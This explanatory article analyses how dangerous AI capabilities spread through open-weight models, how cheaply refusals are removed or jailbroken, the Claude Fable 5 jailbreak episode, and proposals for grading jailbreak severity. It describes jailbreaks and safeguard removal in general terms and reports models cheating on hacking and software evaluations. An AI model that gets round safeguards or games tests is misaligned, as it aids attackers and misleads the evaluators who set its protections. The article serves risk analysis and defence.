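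Training becomes more efficient over time, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar and newer algorithms need fewer operations to get the same result. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. This keeps the biggest spenders ahead, especially as they have also raised their budgets faster than anyone else.

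A dangerous capability should therefore appear first in a large company's model. A mid-sized company can reproduce it later, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large company has a better model, which it may be able to use for defence. For example, it could find software flaws before attackers using weaker models can exploit them.

A lead helps more in some fields than in others, though. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks if performance on a task reaches a ceiling, because followers keep improving after the leader has stopped.

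### How fast does the cost fall?

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If both trends continue, a training run that costs C today will cost, after t months,

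C / (2^(t/9) × 2^(t/24)).

A model that costs $100 million to train today, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost, would cost about $7.9 million in two years. Better algorithms would cut the cost roughly sixfold, and cheaper chips would halve what was left.

The nine-month figure is old and comes from a different kind of AI. For language models, the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of training computation and a single capability score that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took less than a sixth as many and scores 133. Between those two models, the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, close to the older rate. GLM-4.7, from December 2025, scores slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out ten months earlier, and took less than a seventh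 of the computation. This later pair suggests much faster progress, a pace at which the computation needed would halve every three and a half months.

Pairs like these give only a rough idea of the rate. The scores and computation figures are uncertain, and anyone can find a dramatic example by comparing an efficient model with an inefficient one. The follower may also have learned from the leader's answers, a form of distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and replicate their capabilities. A follower that does this costs less to train partly because the leader has already done some of the work. Distillation therefore makes the pairs a poor measure of algorithmic progress, but it spreads capability just as well as a better algorithm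 does.

### Published weights shorten the wait

At the rates in the worked example, a group with $1 million would have to wait more than three and a half years to train the $100 million model itself. But if a richer developer publishes a comparable model, the group doesn't have to train one. The wait therefore depends mostly on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and on whether well-funded companies keep publishing their weights.

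In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate this lag at four to eight months. The lower figure came from a set of standard benchmarks. The higher one, which the institute treats as an upper bound, came from the length of tasks models could complete.

Several groups have newer estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a result for GLM-5.3, the successor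 to GLM-5.2. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
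| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The true lag in general ability is probably towards the upper end of these figures. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Epoch AI adds that companies with closed models sometimes hold back their best ones, which makes them look less advanced than they are.

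It's hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so its newer figure is a clear drop. But Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in early 2026, and Epoch's October figure for hacking is no lower than AISI's July figure.

Attackers also have to run the model, which has become cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Attackers can also run some models on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

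### What happens to the safeguards?

Publishing the weights removes most of the layers that protect a commercial model. Monitoring, filters and account bans depend on the developer running the model, so users who run their own copy can leave them out. Refusal training stays in the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove it cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computation. One person can do this and share the altered copy with everyone else, and the developer can't recall it.

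Attackers often don't need to alter a model's weights to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed that model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent testers have found similar results for other open models. FAR.AI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards almost every time, and AISI encountered only occasional refusals from the model in its own hacking tests, which it overcame by asking again.

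### Can a developer protect a model that anyone can alter?

A developer could leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. An attacker who removed the model's refusals would then gain little, because the model would never have learned the material. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but says it remains unclear how targeted and effective the technique is in practice.

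Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to suit biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on making a virus more dangerous without losing much else, whereas finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as writing good software. An attacker can still supply the missing material by training the model further or giving it the documents to read. That takes some expertise, so the method should hinder novices more than it hinders trained scientists.

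In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to build safeguards into the weights so that further training can't easily undo them. Zhang and colleagues similarly protected refusals against compression by training with simulated errors. But compression weakens refusals only by accident, while an attacker chooses changes to remove them, can try as many as he likes in private, and keeps the first version that works. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute saw some promising methods but reported limited progress in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work.

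Perfect tamper resistance may not be necessary. If removing a model's safeguards cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch, publishing the weights would give attackers little. Removing them from current models costs a few thousand dollars, which is far less. Both methods also depend on the developer choosing to use them, and the original worry was about developers who wouldn't.

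### Why not keep the weights private?

Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers give the weights of their most advanced models only to responsible researchers. This would slow the spread of capability, but it would also deprive many legitimate users of access to them. Companies can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending data elsewhere. Users can adapt these models, and the original developer can't later change or withdraw them. Safety researchers also need access to weights.

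Demand for these models is strong. On 20 November 2026 two US House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that the models were spreading because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

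None of that is misuse, and much of the report concerns dependence on China, not jailbreaks, but it is still relevant to whether restrictions are practical. A ban by one country would burden its own businesses while criminals kept downloading the models from elsewhere. The chairmen also recommend building an American alternative, which would reduce the dependence but could put another capable set of weights into circulation. The US government's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

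### How much can society do in the meantime?

Even if nobody can stop a dangerous capability from spreading, society can prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time before the capability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer can be longer than the lag between releases, because defenders may see the capability coming and attackers may need time to learn to use it. It can be shorter if someone jailbreaks the closed model first, so safeguards on the leading models still matter.

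In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, so the gap between the two models was four or five months. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time.

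The open model seems close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. It is weaker at longer operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading closed models.

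There is little public evidence so far of the damage critics feared. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions around the same time with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, less capable open models were already good enough to cause serious harm.

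Finding 10,000 flaws also protects nobody until users install the fixes, and published fixes can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before the updates reached users, at about $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore have to distribute fixes faster as well as find flaws sooner, and some can't. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web, says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders too, and that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach.

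Defenders can't patch the target of a biological attack as they would patch software, so getting a better model first may help them less. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the physical inputs, for example by restricting laboratory equipment and requiring companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences. Such controls work the same way whether the instructions came from a jailbroken chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

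## Are capabilities growing faster than defences?

Judging by the best-known figures, defences seem to be improving much faster than capabilities. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which is about a 1.7-fold increase in six months. The expert time needed to jailbreak a leading system rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

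But the 1.7 figure is for hacking, while the 40 figure is for biological misuse, one of the domains that companies defend best. The 40 figure also comes from a single pair of models. In biology, the institute compared models with PhD-level experts instead of estimating a doubling time. On open-ended questions, models went from about 40% below the experts' score in 2022 to about 60% above it in 2025.

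The units would differ even within one domain. A hacking task that takes an expert two hours isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one that takes an hour, and a jailbreak that takes twice as long to find doesn't deter half of all attackers. Extending the defence figure also gives absurd results. Another year of growth at 40 times every six months would turn 7 hours into 11,200, which is more than five years of full-time work. In June 2026 the institute's testers got malicious answers out of Claude Fable 5 within a few hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). That jailbreak wasn't universal and came from the institute's cybersecurity work, so it isn't comparable with the biology figure, but it gives no reason to expect attacks to take years.

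### How fast are capabilities growing?

Estimates of capability growth have risen since the eight-month figure. Most now use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. Testers estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve such as

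logit(P) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the expert takes, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so P is 50%. If β is 0.7, the model completes about a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks a quarter as long.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the stricter 80% standard. By February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time for a broader set of mostly software tasks is about 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about an hour in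 March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

| Tasks and date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| Hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
| Mostly software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 times |

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AISI similarly found that its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

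AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models, though. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

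Doublings in task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's horizon had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the nearly flat range can't explain the growth since then. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, it could explain some of the growth in AISI's hacking figures, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was only 16 minutes.

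Longer horizons on tests may not mean equally large gains in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. A criminal attacking a real company probably faces messy work too, so harm may grow more slowly than the test results.

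Capability may also be growing faster in some domains than others. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Hacking can be checked in the same way, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but much of laboratory biology can't. If that difference matters, capability is growing fastest in hacking, where many companies' defences are weaker than in biology.

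### When a model crosses a threshold

A doubling time can hide sudden jumps in capability. AISI tests hacking agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into step by step. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security than the earlier ones, and its builders didn't plant a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Astra came out less than three months after Sol's first preview.

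In OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. But on this range, the hacking ability that those refusals are meant to block went from absent in Sol to dependable in Astra, so a ratio of the two changes isn't meaningful. Even a small remaining failure rate for Astra creates a risk that didn't exist before, because a jailbroken Sol couldn't have broken into such a network at all.

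AISI ran both models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so the range results are a good measure of the capabilities those safeguards have to restrict, but they don't show what an ordinary user could do. Unlike the simulated network, a real company also has staff who may notice an intruder and respond.

### What should be compared?

A more useful comparison is between what an attacker has to spend and what a successful jailbreak would allow. For a criminal who wants money, write C for the cost of finding a working jailbreak and N for the number of tasks it helps with before the developer patches it or bans the account. Write V for the value of each task done with the jailbroken model, and U for the value of the same task done with freely available tools. The jailbreak pays if

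N × (V − U) > C.

Suppose that a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and lasts for ten tasks, each worth $800 more to the attacker than it would be with free tools. The attacker gains $8,000 from the tasks and so loses $2,000 overall. If a more capable model doubles the gain per task, the same jailbreak brings in $16,000 and makes a profit of $6,000. The developer can make it unprofitable again by raising the cost of finding it above $16,000, or by detecting misuse sooner, so that it lasts for six tasks at most. A test of how long a jailbreak takes to find doesn't measure faster detection.

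The value of a jailbreak also depends on what attackers can do with free models. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. At the 4.7-month doubling rate, a jailbroken frontier model could therefore handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a free one could. If that lag stays constant while both kinds of model improve, the ratio stays the same but the absolute difference, V − U, keeps growing, so jailbreaks still become more valuable. If the lag shrinks, jailbreaks may lose some of their value, but only because attackers can do the same things without them.

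The formula suits terrorists less well, since they don't need an attack to be profitable. For them, the resources an attack requires act as a barrier, and the risk depends mainly on how many people can overcome it and how much damage each could do. Twenty experts with months to spare may be more dangerous than thousands of people who give up after an hour.

Few studies measure how much people gain from a model's help. In one, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a laboratory task involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54% of the AI group would have. The institute also found that novices could succeed at difficult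 laboratory tasks with a model's help.

This result and the 7-hour jailbreak both concern biology, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the two headline rates. But each was measured at only one time, so they can't show how fast capabilities or defences are changing. The attacker might also get worse answers than the participants did because of the jailbreak tax, although that tax has become small for the most capable models. Finding out whether defences are keeping up would require repeating both kinds of study on successive models, with safeguards on for the jailbreak attempts and a realistic jailbreak in place for the participants.

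### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had only a few days to judge how harmful one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed method for doing so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

The first warnings came almost immediately. On 9 June Davies announced that the UK institute's team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. After the first few hours, the team spent two more days on dedicated testing and extended the jailbreak so that it sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task that used tools. Researchers at Amazon also got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it wrote code showing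 how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary and other officials about the findings.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline. Anthropic says the Amazon report led to the order, though early reports linked it to the British finding.

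The government's stated reason was national security. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns.

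Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and warned that applying such a standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It then ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in its study of the jailbreak tax, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

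If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing beyond what existing tools offered for the tasks in the report (V − U was close to zero). That is a strong argument against treating the report as an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether the same method could have unlocked something worse. The British team's progress with multi-step tasks was a reason to worry about that, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the danger. But Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by the end of June, and FAR.AI found none in July, although it tested the strengthened version with attacks fixed in advance.

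The order was also poorly matched to the problem. It covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to work with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards changed little for them. The order took a powerful tool away from people defending networks. The MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

Anthropic's repair took less than three weeks. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

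### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute came from the lack of a shared standard. Anthropic noted that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to intervene. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
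| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts much more help than existing tools and weaker models do |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The attack needs little skill and works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and available online |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from a jailbreak, and the other two scores measure how soon it could cause serious harm. Amazon's technique would score close to zero for capability gain and low for breadth. Its discoverability score would depend on whether anyone published the technique.

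The June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and the choice could change the result. If testers add the scores, a well-known, easy jailbreak could score as fairly serious even if it unlocks nothing new. If they multiply them, any zero makes the total zero, so the same jailbreak would count as harmless. Multiplying seems to reflect harm better, but it makes the result depend heavily on a capability score that testers may have to estimate quickly.

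The capability score also falls once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, even though the attackers are no less dangerous than before. This makes sense when a company is deciding what to patch, because patching won't help if attackers can use something else. But falling scores would be weak evidence that society had become safer.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and planned to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures reduce N, the number of tasks an attacker can complete before the jailbreak stops working.

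### Do faster releases weaken defences?

A fast release schedule could leave developers too little time to build safeguards and testers too little time to find flaws. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, then released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, then Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 in November. Each company brought out a new leading model about every ten or eleven weeks.

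Suppose outside experts need three weeks to find most of a model's serious weaknesses, and they start on release day. A model that is replaced after ten weeks is then poorly tested for 30% of that time, and one replaced after five weeks for 60%. The true effect is probably smaller, because developers reuse classifiers, and flaws found in one version help them defend the next. Some changes can also arrive without a new product. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview and found it did better than the first, completing a range that no model had completed before.

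Testing before launch helps, and it can be quick. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's lost refusals within two weeks of giving SecureBio access. Fable 5 is a less reassuring example. Davies published his team's progress towards a jailbreak on launch day, so skilled testers were still making headway when the public got access. More time might have helped, but the jailbreak was only partly successful, and Anthropic had never claimed that the model was impossible to jailbreak.

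Companies have also held models back. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public two months after the limited release of Mythos Preview. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. This could mean that the company took the danger seriously or that it had started too late, and probably both are partly true.

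The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, first limiting it to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said that this shouldn't become the long-term default. It also described the model's safeguards as its strongest yet, so the delay doesn't show that they were unfinished.

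Delaying a release isn't enough if the developer doesn't use the time well. Z.ai, for example, waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards. These examples involve very different companies and products, so they can't show how much an extra week of testing helps. A fair test would compare many launches by similarly careful developers and check whether models released in a hurry were easier to jailbreak.

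Fast progress makes it harder to measure what models can do. Developers need to know a model's capabilities before deciding how well to protect it, but even the hardest tests now become easy quickly. Models can also distort the results by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. If testers don't notice the cheating, they may think a model has skills it lacks and recommend the wrong protection.

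### Speed or investment?

Several official bodies think protection is falling behind. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. In the summer, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had said of AI's cyber risks that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The Center for AI Safety also worries that accelerating progress will affect society's ability to manage new risks.

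These warnings deserve weight, especially from agencies that see attacks the public doesn't. But they are mostly about AI's growing ability to hack, and offer little evidence about whether jailbreaks are getting easier. Attackers can outpace a hospital's defences even if every commercial chatbot refuses to help them.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that how well defences hold up depends on company effort, which is the main alternative to the view that it depends on the speed of AI development. The quick repair of Fable 5 supports the institute's explanation. So does the gap between companies that released models in the same months, which would be hard to explain if fast progress weakened all defences equally.

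Investment and speed are connected, though, because a company in a race may put its best people on the next model instead of on safeguards, and each launch gives the safeguards team more to check. Progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

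The same tools could speed up defensive research, as OpenAI's automated attacker already does. Whether they will speed it up enough depends partly on how a company spends the extra effort. If the gain from a jailbreak doubles every 4.7 months, like the hacking horizon, it grows 5.9-fold in a year, and the attacker's cost has to grow as much to keep the balance. In Howe and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers, the attacker's cost grew more slowly than the defender's spending on adversarial training. If it grew as the square root of that spending (a slope of 0.5), the developer would have to multiply its spending by about 34 each year to keep up.

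No company could keep that up for long by doing more of the same training. But the best defences have improved by adding new layers, such as classifiers and faster patching, and Anthropic's newer classifiers cost less to run. The case for investment is strongest if researchers keep finding new kinds of defence, and much weaker if the recent gains came from adding obvious protections that had been missing, because a company can only add those once.
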